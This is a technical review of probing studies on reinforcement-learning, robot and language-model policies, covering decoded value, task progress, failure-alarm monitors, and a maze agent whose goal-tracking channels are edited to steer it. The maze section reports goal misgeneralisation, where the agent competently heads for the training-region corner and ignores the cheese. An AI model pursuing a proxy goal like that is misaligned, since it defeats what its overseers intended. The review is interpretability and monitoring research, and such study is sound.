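They mainly wanted to compare ways of training an image network without rewards. Their method, ST-DIM, trains a network to match parts of one screen with the next screen. On frames from random play, probes on ST-DIM networks averaged an F1 of 0.68. Probes on an untrained network averaged 0.44, always guessing the most common value gave 0.14, and a network trained directly on the labels reached 0.82.

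In an appendix, the team probed PPO agents trained for 50 million frames, using frames from the agents' own play with some random actions mixed in. The table gives F1 scores for five games and the average for all 22.

| Game | Agent's mean game score | Commonest value | Untrained network | PPO agent | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
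| Boxing | 93 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Average of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The PPO agents did worse than an untrained network in 20 games, tied in Asteroids and did better only in Tennis. Failed training does not explain the gap, because without the five games where the agent's average game score was zero or less, the average probe scores are still 0.35 for the untrained networks and 0.26 for the agents. Anand and colleagues called these results preliminary and said they needed thorough study with other policies and models.

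### Playing well when the variables are hard to decode

The Pong agent got the highest possible score, 21, although probes could barely decode the ball, the paddles or the score from its features. Several of the probed variables are of little use for choosing actions. A point in Pong is worth the same at 3–3 as at 15–3, so the agent can ignore the score. The number of lives may not matter either, because the team's settings ended an episode whenever the agent lost a life, so the remaining lives did not affect the return.

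An agent may also need only a relation between two variables. To return the ball in Pong, it could use the difference in height between the ball and its paddle. If a network stored only this difference, and the two heights were independent and equally variable, a linear probe would predict the ball's height with an R² of 0.5. But a skilled agent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so the difference stays near zero whatever the ball's height, and the R² falls toward 0.

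The scoring method is also strict, because a 256-way classifier gets no credit for a near miss. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of 160 columns, a probe that always places it one pixel from its true position would have an R² of 0.9995 but an accuracy of 0.

Despite the low scores, the features contained the critic's value estimate. As in the Sokoban agent, the actor and critic had linear output layers that took the same features as input, so a linear probe could reproduce the critic's output exactly, even in Pong.

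Later work shows that an agent can play well with little information about the screen. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights. One Pong agent scored +19.4 with only 3 of the 64 units in its first trained layer still active. Its actor and critic therefore received all their information about the screen through three numbers, which could hardly specify every variable in the Pong benchmark to the exact byte.

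Each of the three units alone predicted value poorly, with a linear R² between 0.08 and 0.27, but a small neural network given all three reached an R² of 0.993. This is unsurprising because the critic computes its output from the same three units.

One of the units correlated with value but hardly differed between actions, and removing it cut the agent's score to +7.4. Norton concluded that this unit encodes value. But the next layer feeds both the actor and the critic and can combine this unit with the other two units, so the unit may still help to choose actions.

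Norton took the number of active units as a measure of a game's complexity, but withdrew that claim in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026). Pong's bright, mostly unchanging screen was the main cause of its low count. Subtracting the average screen from every frame left 59 to 63 units active, compared with 3 to 6 without the subtraction. Three units can support expert play, but an ordinary Pong agent need not be so compressed. The agents with random image layers needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an ordinary agent to reach an even score.

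Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used the same memory labels to probe world models, which are networks that learn to predict a game's future screens. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in one model and 0.81 in the other, and in Pong they reached at least 0.95. Predicting the next screen requires the ball's position, whereas choosing a move may require only part of that information.

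In Zhang's Breakout baselines, a probe on the raw pixels predicted the score with an R² of 0.9998 and the paddle's position with 0.999, but failed completely on the ball. Decoding the score or the paddle's position from a network almost perfectly is therefore almost no evidence of what the network has learned. Zhang also shifted one model's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed its predictions more. Larger shifts in almost any direction would probably do the same, and the study did not compare the probes' directions with random ones.

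### Reward probes and later performance

Labels from a console's memory exist only for games whose code someone has annotated. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed two targets that apply more widely: whether a reward occurs in the current state, and which action an expert would take there.

The team wanted a way to compare image encoders with little compute before using them for reinforcement learning. Each encoder learned from 1.5 million frames of Atari play without seeing the game's rewards. The team then froze it and fitted linear probes in nine games. Rewards occurred in only 1.5% to 13.2% of the frames in the reward-probe data, so the team scored the probes by F1 instead of accuracy.

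The study measured later performance by training an agent on top of each frozen encoder for 100,000 steps, with ten runs per game. It scaled the results so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, and averaged the middle half of the runs. A probe took about ten minutes, and each training run took 8 to 12 hours.

Rank correlation measures how well the probe scores predict the order of the encoders. With n encoders and d_i the difference between encoder i's two ranks, it is

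$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Ranking the nine encoders tabulated by Zhang and colleagues by reward probe and by later performance gives squared rank differences that sum to 8, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/720, or about 0.93. They reported a weaker correlation, 0.39, for the expert-action probe. Probes for the console's memory variables could be compared in only four of the games, where their correlation with performance was 0.53, compared with 0.78 for the reward probe.

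*On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reused both probes on 26 Atari games. Its results for eleven pretrained encoders give a rank correlation of about 0.95 for reward and 0.89 for the expert's action. Another team thus reproduced the reward result on more games, and the action probe did better than before.

These correlations across encoders are not evidence about how any one policy makes its decisions. A better encoder could improve both scores just by representing the screen more accurately. Results for single games were also much less reliable. In the 2022 study, the correlation was statistically significant in only three of the nine games.

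The choice of agent probably strengthened the link. Both studies trained agents with Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, so each agent had to predict action values from the frozen features. An encoder that makes reward easy to decode helps such an agent, but it might be less useful to an actor that never predicts value.

Zhang and colleagues describe the reward probe as a lower bound on how well an encoder can represent value, because immediate reward resembles value with a very small discount. The bound is not strict. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 now and a reward of about 1.11 on the next step have the same return. If a network stored only the return, it would represent value perfectly, but a reward probe could not tell these two cases apart.

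### Future events decoded from OpenAI Five

Dota 2 tests a much longer range. Two teams of five players try to destroy each other's bases in a match that lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions in 2019, chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per match. A copy of the same network controlled each player, built around an LSTM, a recurrent layer with 4,096 activations (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

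Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small nonlinear networks to predict future events from the LSTM's state. The targets included destroying an enemy building, losing one of the team's own, reaching a place on the map, and the rewards for killing and penalties for dying. They used two kinds of label, where x_t is the event or reward observed at step t:

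$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t) \quad \text{(events)}, \qquad y_t = \gamma\, y_{t+1} + x_t \quad \text{(rewards)}$$

The event labels measure how close the next event is, and the reward labels are returns. The labels used a discount of 1 − 1/900, which gives a time constant of about two minutes. An event 30 seconds away has a label of 0.78, and one 90 seconds away has 0.47. The agent's own discount, 1 − 1/6300, has a time constant seven times as long.

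A decoded proximity combines how soon an event will happen with how likely it is. A prediction of 0.78 could mean that a tower will certainly fall in 30 seconds, or that it has an 85% chance of falling in 10 seconds. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading these predictions as probabilities.

Labels were hard to get because each training slice covered only 34 seconds of play, and a tower might fall long after that. The decoders therefore used their own prediction at the end of each slice in place of the unseen future, much as a critic's one-step error uses the value of the next state.

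Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. The decoders typically predicted objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they did better on later versions of the agent. Accuracy for the team's own objectives peaked after about 10,000 versions, while accuracy for the enemy's was still improving at 56,000. These gains suggest that training added predictive information to the LSTM's state. But the study did not include a decoder trained directly on the game data, which included the positions of visible players and the health of buildings, and such a decoder might also predict many attacks half a minute ahead.

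We would expect the decoders to have some success, because the actor and critic shared the LSTM and the reward included kills, deaths and the destruction of buildings. Most of the decoders did not alter the agent, because the team blocked their training signal from reaching it. The exception was the decoder for the chance of winning, which is the value when the discount is 1 and the only reward is for victory. Berner and colleagues report that this decoder passed a small training signal into the LSTM, so it was not purely a probe.

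That decoder still produced useful estimates. Matches differ at the start almost only in which characters the two teams have picked. The researchers computed the decoder's prediction for all 4.9 million possible lineups and built a drafting program that used the results to choose characters.

Raiman and colleagues interpret the decoded objectives as evidence that the agent plans ahead. In one game against the champions, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower, then stopped predicting it when an enemy character came to defend the tower. This could mean that the agent abandoned a plan, or only that the attack became less likely with a defender there. The decoders could also predict when the enemy would destroy one of the team's buildings, which was not the agent's plan. The LSTM's state can therefore contain information about events that the agent does not intend to bring about.

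## Success and progress decoded from robot and language policies

Much of the value information in game-playing agents comes from a critic that shares layers with the actor and trains them to predict return. Robot policies that learn by imitation have no critic and receive no reward. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Its loss measures only how closely those movements match recorded demonstrations, so if a probe can predict success from its activations, they contain that information even though the model was not trained to predict success.

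### Predicting success from robot policies

Zhang and colleagues, whose robot study supplied several of the controls described earlier, looked for such information on LIBERO-Goal, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as pushing a plate or placing a bottle on a wine rack. They used 311,719 frames from 1,400 attempts, some successful and some failed. In a successful attempt of T steps, the probe's target at step t is

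$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t}$$

and in a failed attempt it is 0 at every step. The target is 1 on the last step of a success, 0.61 fifty steps before that and 0.37 a hundred steps before. This is the return the attempt would have earned if finishing the task paid 1 and nothing else paid anything. Every network processed the same attempts, so the target records how those attempts turned out, which may differ from how the probed policy would have done from the same position.

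The table gives the R² of linear probes on held-out attempts at tasks in the probes' training data and on tasks absent from it. Pi0.5, OpenVLA and Pi0 are robot policies. CLIP is an image encoder trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2 is an image encoder trained on images alone.

| Input to the probe | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
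| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the episode completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Most of the information seems to come from the image. An image of a plate almost at its destination shows that success is near, and a probe can detect this from any network that preserves the image's main features. CLIP was not trained to control robots, but it scores within 0.04 of Pi0.5 on unseen tasks, and the untrained random projection also recovers much of the information. The robot policies' small lead is uncertain because each row shows the network's best layer, and a network with many layers has more chances to score well.

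Pi0.5's best layer in both columns was its vision encoder, which processes images before the model combines them with the instruction. Pi0, an earlier model in the same line, scored far lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Pi0's features are more specialised for producing actions and have lost information about outcomes. If so, a policy can produce actions without encoding success in a form a linear probe can read.

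### What the matched pairs control for

In the matched-pair test, the probe ranks two frames from the same task and time step. Suppose both come from step 60 of successful attempts, one lasting 80 steps and the other 140. Their targets are 0.83 and 0.45, and the probe is right if it scores the first frame higher. The 92% average given earlier covers ten Pi0.5 probes with different layers and random seeds, each tested on 4,605 pairs. The main probe reached 94%, and none fell below 89%.

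Zhang and colleagues compared these results with a shuffled control, which scored about 50%. The control randomly swaps which frame of each pair counts as the better one, so even a perfect probe would score about 50% on it. This shows that the scoring is fair, but not that the information comes from the robot policy. Running CLIP and the random projection on the same pairs would have been more informative, but the study reports the paired-frame test only for Pi0.5.

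Another check changed the written instruction but kept the image the same. The vision encoder's features do not depend on the instruction, so they did not change. The best-scoring probe, which reads those features, therefore had information about the robot's goal only to the extent that the image revealed it. In later layers the probe's score did change, but not consistently in favour of the true instruction. One probe scored the true instruction higher in 54% of pairs. The average change ranged from −1.40 for opening the top drawer to +1.24 for the wine rack, although the target only runs from 0 to 1. A probe that estimated success at the instructed task should usually give a higher score to the instruction the robot was following.

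### Choosing actions with the probe

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the decoded signal could improve behaviour. At each decision, Pi0.5 proposed 16 action sequences. A selector ran the first five actions of each in the simulator and recorded whether the task succeeded, the simulator's reward, and the probe's score for the resulting image. If any candidates completed the task, the selector chose the one with the highest probe score. If none did, it rescaled the rewards and probe scores across the 16 candidates and chose the one with the highest sum of the two. It then reset the simulator and executed the chosen candidate's first five actions.

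The table compares the selector with greedy decoding, which carries out the policy's default output, and with a random choice among the 16 candidates.

| Task | Episodes | Greedy | Random choice | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The gains over random choice on the first two tasks are probably real, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.026. In a follow-up run that supplied half of the episodes on each of these tasks, the selector succeeded 133 times in 300, compared with 99 for random choice. There was no clear gain on the drawer task.

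It is much less clear how much the probe contributed to the improvement, because the success check is powerful by itself. Suppose the robot is close to finishing and each sampled sequence has a 10% chance of completing the task. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A selector that tried all of them in a simulator and kept a success would do far better than the policy even if the probe's scores were random. Testing the same selector without the probe would settle this, but the study's main results do not include that comparison. The probe may still have mattered earlier in the episode. If the simulator gives reward only for finishing, all the unfinished candidates tie on reward, and the probe's score decides between them.

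Zhang and colleagues also trained a less compute-intensive scorer to copy the selector's preferences. Compared with random choice, it raised successes from 35 to 43 out of 50 on opening the top drawer but lowered them from 25 to 23 on the middle drawer. The full selector took about 480 seconds per episode on the plate task, compared with 22 for greedy decoding.

### Usable by a selector and used by the policy

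Zhang and colleagues call the signal "behaviorally usable", which is true in the sense that a program outside the network can use the probe's score to make a better choice. The selector experiment doesn't test whether the network itself relies on the signal when it produces an action, because the policy's weights and activations were unchanged and it proposed its 16 candidates without access to the probe's scores.

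The selector also had information that the policy lacked, because it scored simulator images of what would happen after each candidate action. Pi0.5 sees only the present scene when it chooses an action. To use the same signal, it would have to predict the result of each movement and evaluate that prediction, and the experiment does not test whether it does either.

A selector that scored the simulated images with the CLIP probe might work nearly as well, given CLIP's R². Its success would not show that the policy uses CLIP's information, because CLIP does not choose any of the robot's actions. If anything, a gain from outside selection suggests that the policy leaves some information unused. A policy that already made full use of that information would put its best candidate first, so reranking would help little.

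### Expected reward as a baseline for training

A training algorithm can also use decoded value. POISE, a method by Choi and colleagues for training language models, takes its baseline from a probe instead of a critic.

For each question, the model writes two answers. The probe's input for each answer combines the activations for the last few words of the question, the activations for the last few words of the reasoning, and the model's average uncertainty about its next word. For the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, this input has 5,123 numbers. A ridge regression uses the input to estimate the chance that the answer is correct, and the algorithm refits the regression during training to keep up with the changing model.

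Each answer takes its baseline from the other because a baseline must not depend on the action it judges. Suppose the model answers a question correctly half the time, so a baseline of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. If the baseline instead came from a probe that read the answer's own activations and output 0.9 when it was right and 0.1 when it was wrong, the advantages would shrink to +0.1 and −0.1. A probe that recognised correct answers perfectly would reduce them to zero, and the model would learn nothing. When Choi and colleagues used each answer's own estimate as its baseline, the average score on seven mathematics competitions fell from 50.1% to 40.7%, compared with 25.8% for the untrained model.

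The probe's other advantage is that it needs few answers per question. With B answers in a training batch and m answers to each question, the variance of the estimated gradient is

$$\text{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

where Σ_w is the variation between answers to the same question and Σ_b the variation between questions. Methods that use the group's average reward as the baseline need a large m to estimate it well, but the second term grows with m. In the main experiments, a batch of 512 answers covered 256 questions under POISE and 64 under DAPO, the group-average method, which makes the second term four times larger for DAPO.

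The table gives average scores over 17 benchmarks for two models, comparing POISE with three other baselines. RLOO uses the actual reward of the other answer as its baseline, so comparing it with POISE isolates what the probe adds.

| Method | Source of the baseline | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POISE | Probe on the other answer | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| PPO | Separate critic as large as the model | 57.2 | 49.3 |
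| DAPO | Average reward of eight answers | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| RLOO | Reward of the other answer | 56.4 | 48.3 |

The gains are small, but they appear in both models. On their project page, Choi and colleagues report an earlier comparison on mathematics alone, using Qwen3-4B. POISE scored 50.0% and DAPO scored 50.8%, but POISE trained in 36 hours and DAPO in 49 hours.

The probe's predictions correlated better than a separately trained critic's with the average reward of eight answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On one mathematics dataset the correlation was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic, whose input did not include a finished attempt. In a slightly different test on the same kind of data, a probe limited to the question's activations reached 0.57, and one limited to the reasoning's activations reached 0.82. Most of the probe's lead therefore seems to come from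 information about how an attempt went. The critic also had only 4,096 examples to train billions of weights.

The most predictive activations come from the end of the reasoning, when the model has made most of its choices. An estimate that becomes accurate only then could not have guided those choices, although it could still influence the final answer. The weaker estimate from the question alone was available from the start, so the model could have used it throughout.

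Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked more directly for evidence that models use value information internally. They trained value probes on language models and found that fewer than 1% of a layer's activations carried most of the predictive information. Setting the most important 1% to zero in one early layer cut a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75% to an average of 20%, while zeroing a random 1% had little effect. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected activations may just be unusually large. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the model used an estimate of value, since deleting anything essential to reasoning would have the same effect.

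### Progress probes as failure alarms

A robot monitor needs only external usability. If a probe can tell in time that an attempt is going wrong, a person or another program can stop the robot. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built such a monitor for Pi0.5 from successful attempts alone. The label at step t of an attempt that lasts T steps is 1 − t/T, the fraction of time remaining, so it falls from 1 to 0. A linear probe learns to predict this label from the activations, and the monitor compares the prediction with the normal schedule:

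$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Here ζ̂ is the probe's prediction and μ_T is the average length of a successful attempt. The alarm sounds when s exceeds a threshold. Suppose successful attempts take 100 steps on average and the robot gets stuck at step 30, so the prediction stays at 0.7. By step 50 the schedule has fallen to 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.2 the alarm sounds just after that.

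Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 simulated attempts, half of them failures. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success; guessing would give 0.5. For whole attempts, the progress probe reached 0.91, and the detector from *SAFE* (2025), a small nonlinear network trained on failures as well as successes, reached 0.93. On tasks not used in training, both scored about 0.90. The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per step, compared with 550 for Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video.

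Part of the monitor's score may come from elapsed time alone. Even if the probe always output the same number, s would rise with time, and any attempt that ran long enough would trigger the alarm. Failed attempts tend to run until the time limit, while successful ones end early. A monitor that only compared elapsed time with the average might therefore separate many of them, but the study's baselines do not include such a monitor. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successes, the progress probe caught 19% of failures by halfway through the attempt and 64% by the end.

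On a real robot arm with six tasks, the overall AUROC for individual moments was 0.78, against 0.75 for a version of Robometer adapted to the tasks. Scores ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a spill changes little in the image. The six task scores average 0.72, so the overall figure may come from pooling the tasks instead of averaging them. A monitor that flags activations unlike those in successful attempts had a higher average, 0.76.

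### Warning before it is too late

A failure alarm is useful only if the robot can still recover. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured when recovery was still possible by returning the simulator to saved moments of failed attempts and letting OpenVLA try again from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which no more than about 10% of these continuations succeeded. Their probe predicted whether an attempt would fail from activations averaged over the last 40 steps, rewritten as 2,048 features of which only 64 are active at a time.

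Before the point of no return, the probe's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.65 using the original activations, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The table shows the effect of the alarm threshold.

| Threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

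About half of OpenVLA's attempts succeeded, so at the middle threshold, 100 attempts would give about 13 false alarms, 27 useful warnings and 21 failures with no warning in time. Some of the predictive power may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of its attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of those to put two pots on a stove, so a probe that identified only the task would beat chance. Matched pairs like those of Zhang and colleagues would remove this shortcut.

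A probe can also learn to recognize the aftermath of a failure, such as an object lying on the floor. To avoid this, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues marked the moment of failure in each failed attempt and trained their probe only on the steps before it (*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, 2026). This improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned baseline at the same false-alarm rate. Their probe also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp, so that a correction can target it. It has 6.6 million weights and a memory of earlier steps, so it may compute some of its predictions itself instead of reading them from the policy.

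### Whether the policy uses decoded progress

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, examined what information a progress probe uses. A linear probe on Pi0.5's first language-model layer predicted the time remaining with an R² of 0.95. The policy receives only the current images, the robot's position and the instruction, so it cannot count steps, and the probe must be inferring the time from the scene.

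Changing the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, hardly changed the probe's output. The team then trained a new probe at a deeper layer, labelling every frame paired with a swapped instruction as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary attempts fell to 0.33. The first probe may have been insensitive to the swap because the policy was too. In all ten trials with a changed instruction, the robot still reached for the original object.

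Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether the policy uses the progress signal, which works well in an alarm, to choose its actions. They shifted the first layer's activations along the probe's direction by enough to change the probe's reading by 0.2. If the policy used the signal, it should have produced actions from a later stage of the task. The actions did not move toward those of the later stage, and probes on the following layers showed no change in progress. The test covered one direction, one layer and one size of edit, so the policy might still use progress in another form.

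## Goal location decoded from maze-solving and navigation agents

A progress probe estimates how close an agent is to finishing, but not where it is heading. Researchers have looked for the goal's location inside policy networks, most thoroughly in a network that solves mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found activations that track the goal's position and edited them to redirect the agent.

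### An agent with two destinations

Langosco and others had trained the network with PPO on 100,000 Procgen mazes. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, sees a small image of the whole maze, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. During training the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares, so going to the top right worked nearly as well as going to the cheese. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

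The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A logistic regression predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The regression used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these three distances was longer.

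An agent that compared accurate returns would always go to the cheese, however far it was from the corner, because only the cheese gives reward. Yet the distance between cheese and corner was the most informative feature, and prediction accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. An earlier post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), shows one maze where the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

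The evidence for the straight-line distance from the decision square is weaker. Dropping it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. When Mini and colleagues ran the regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, its coefficient was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. The coefficients of the other two features had the same sign in all 13.

None of this rules out an internal value estimate. Squares near the corner were close to reward during training, so a network could have learned to overrate the corner and chosen actions by comparing those mistaken values.

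### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations whose positions correspond to regions of the maze. In channel 55, the activations are about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere, and the positive patch moves when the cheese does. The team inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven that track the cheese this way.

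The study did not train a probe, so it reports no accuracy or R². A probe would probably have done well, but it would have shown little, because the cheese is a distinctively coloured patch that a simple filter could find in the raw pixels. It is more useful to ask whether the agent's behaviour depends on these channels.

To test whether the eleven channels carry only the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations in one maze with those from another, a procedure called resampling. If the hypothesis is right, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other location.

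Across 200 mazes, resampling from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 40% somewhat understates the effect of location, because a new cheese position often requires the same turn as the old one. The 11% shows that the channels also carry something other than the cheese's location.

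A second measurement included eleven randomly chosen channels as a control. The table shows the average change in the agent's action probabilities over all squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The changes are small partly because the average includes many corridor squares where the cheese makes no difference. As expected, the cheese's location mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But 70% of these channels' effect remained when the cheese stayed in the same place, more than the hypothesis predicts. The team suspects it picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent in general.

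### Moving the target by editing one number

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false peak in that channel should attract the agent. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, about nine times its usual peak, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

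They measured the effect with a normalised path probability. For a target t steps from the start, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to each correct move:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

If a route has three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and P is its cube root, about 0.71. Taking the root makes routes of different lengths comparable.

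The team removed the cheese from 13×13 mazes and targeted every open square in turn. The average P was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. P is a per-move probability, not a success rate. On a route of 20 moves, the agent would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of following the route exactly at 0.647 per move, and about 1 in 1,450 at 0.695. Its chance of reaching the target is higher, because it can still arrive after a wrong step.

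Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The team concluded that the network also tracks cheese outside these eleven channels. Another possible reason is that one very large number does not closely match the pattern that real cheese produces.

Targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner were harder to reach. A member of the team estimated offhand that editing about eleven activations worked half the time for the top-left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom-right. The edits still raised the path probability for targets at every distance from that route.

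### Why subtracting the cheese vector worked and adding it did not

Mini and colleagues also tried an edit that affects the whole layer. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at the start both times, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

$$c = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{maze without cheese})$$

They then subtracted this cheese vector, c, from the layer's activations at every step of the episode. At the starting square, h(with) − c equals h(without) by definition. Once the agent moves, its activations change and the subtraction no longer cancels exactly. Even so, over 100 mazes, subtracting c lowered the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding c had almost no effect.

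The likely explanation is that the vector encodes the presence of cheese at a particular place. Suppose later layers respond only to whether the activation at that place is above 0.3. Subtracting the vector lowers the activation from 0.6 to 0, so those layers no longer detect the cheese. Adding the vector raises it to 1.2, which has the same effect as 0.6 because both are above the threshold. The +5.5 edit worked because it put a signal where there had been none.

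Further tests support this reading. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, whereas a vector for a general drive toward cheese should have worked in any maze. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent, so the vector does more than disturb the network. In all but a few of the mazes the team inspected, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture.

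A reader of the team's earlier post pointed out that subtracting the vector from the input pixels would erase the cheese from the image. The same should hold in later layers that are still processing what the image contains. The reader proposed repeating the subtraction layer by layer, since planning would have begun by the layer where the subtraction stops working.

### Belief or motive

The earlier post described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". Another reader asked why the channel was not just the agent's belief about the cheese's location, which should change when the cheese moves. The team answered that they used "motivation" for any part of the computation that attracts the agent to a target, where the target follows the cheese. By that definition, changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location also changes its motivation. The reader replied that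 editing beliefs would not give reliable control over a more capable agent, whose plans might depend on its beliefs in complicated ways.

This disagreement is partly about words, but part of it can be tested. A belief about the cheese's location determines where the agent would go if it wanted cheese, while a motive determines how far out of its way it will go to get it. Editing the belief should therefore change the agent's target but not its willingness to pursue it, and editing the motive should change only its willingness.

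The experiments fit a belief about where the cheese is better than a motive to seek it. When Mini and colleagues resampled the channels from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to that spot. When they resampled from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored that spot and headed for the corner, as it often does when real cheese is far away. The edit seems to change where the cheese appears to be, and the rest of the network then determines as usual whether the agent pursues it. Adding the cheese vector, the closest the experiments came to strengthening a motive, did not make the agent seek cheese more.

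Setting channel 55 to zero slightly weakened cheese-seeking, which could mean either that the agent was less motivated to reach the cheese or that it perceived the cheese less clearly. The team argued that different channels start slightly different computations. For example, edits to channel 42 affect the agent only in certain parts of the maze. Such a channel might combine the cheese's location with a condition for pursuing it.

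The team found a similar vector for the maze's top-right corner. They altered a maze so that a passage reached the corner, and took the difference in activations between the altered maze and the original. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. Mini and colleagues suggest that the vector raises the priority of the corner, which would make it a motive. It could also indicate that a passage to the corner is open.

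### A goal's location is not its value

Whether the channels encode a belief or a motive, there are three different quantities to distinguish: the goal's location, the reward for reaching it, and the value of the agent's current state. The table shows each of them for an invented maze with a discount of 0.9. The agent walks straight to the cheese in every row except the last.

| Situation | Cheese's location | Reward for the cheese | V(s) |
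|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese is 5 steps away | Square A | 10 | 6.56 |
| Agent starts 10 steps away | Square A | 10 | 3.87 |
| Cheese moves, still 5 steps away | Square B | 10 | 6.56 |
| Cheese is worth less | Square A | 1 | 0.66 |
| Agent goes to the corner and stays there | Square A | 10 | 0 |

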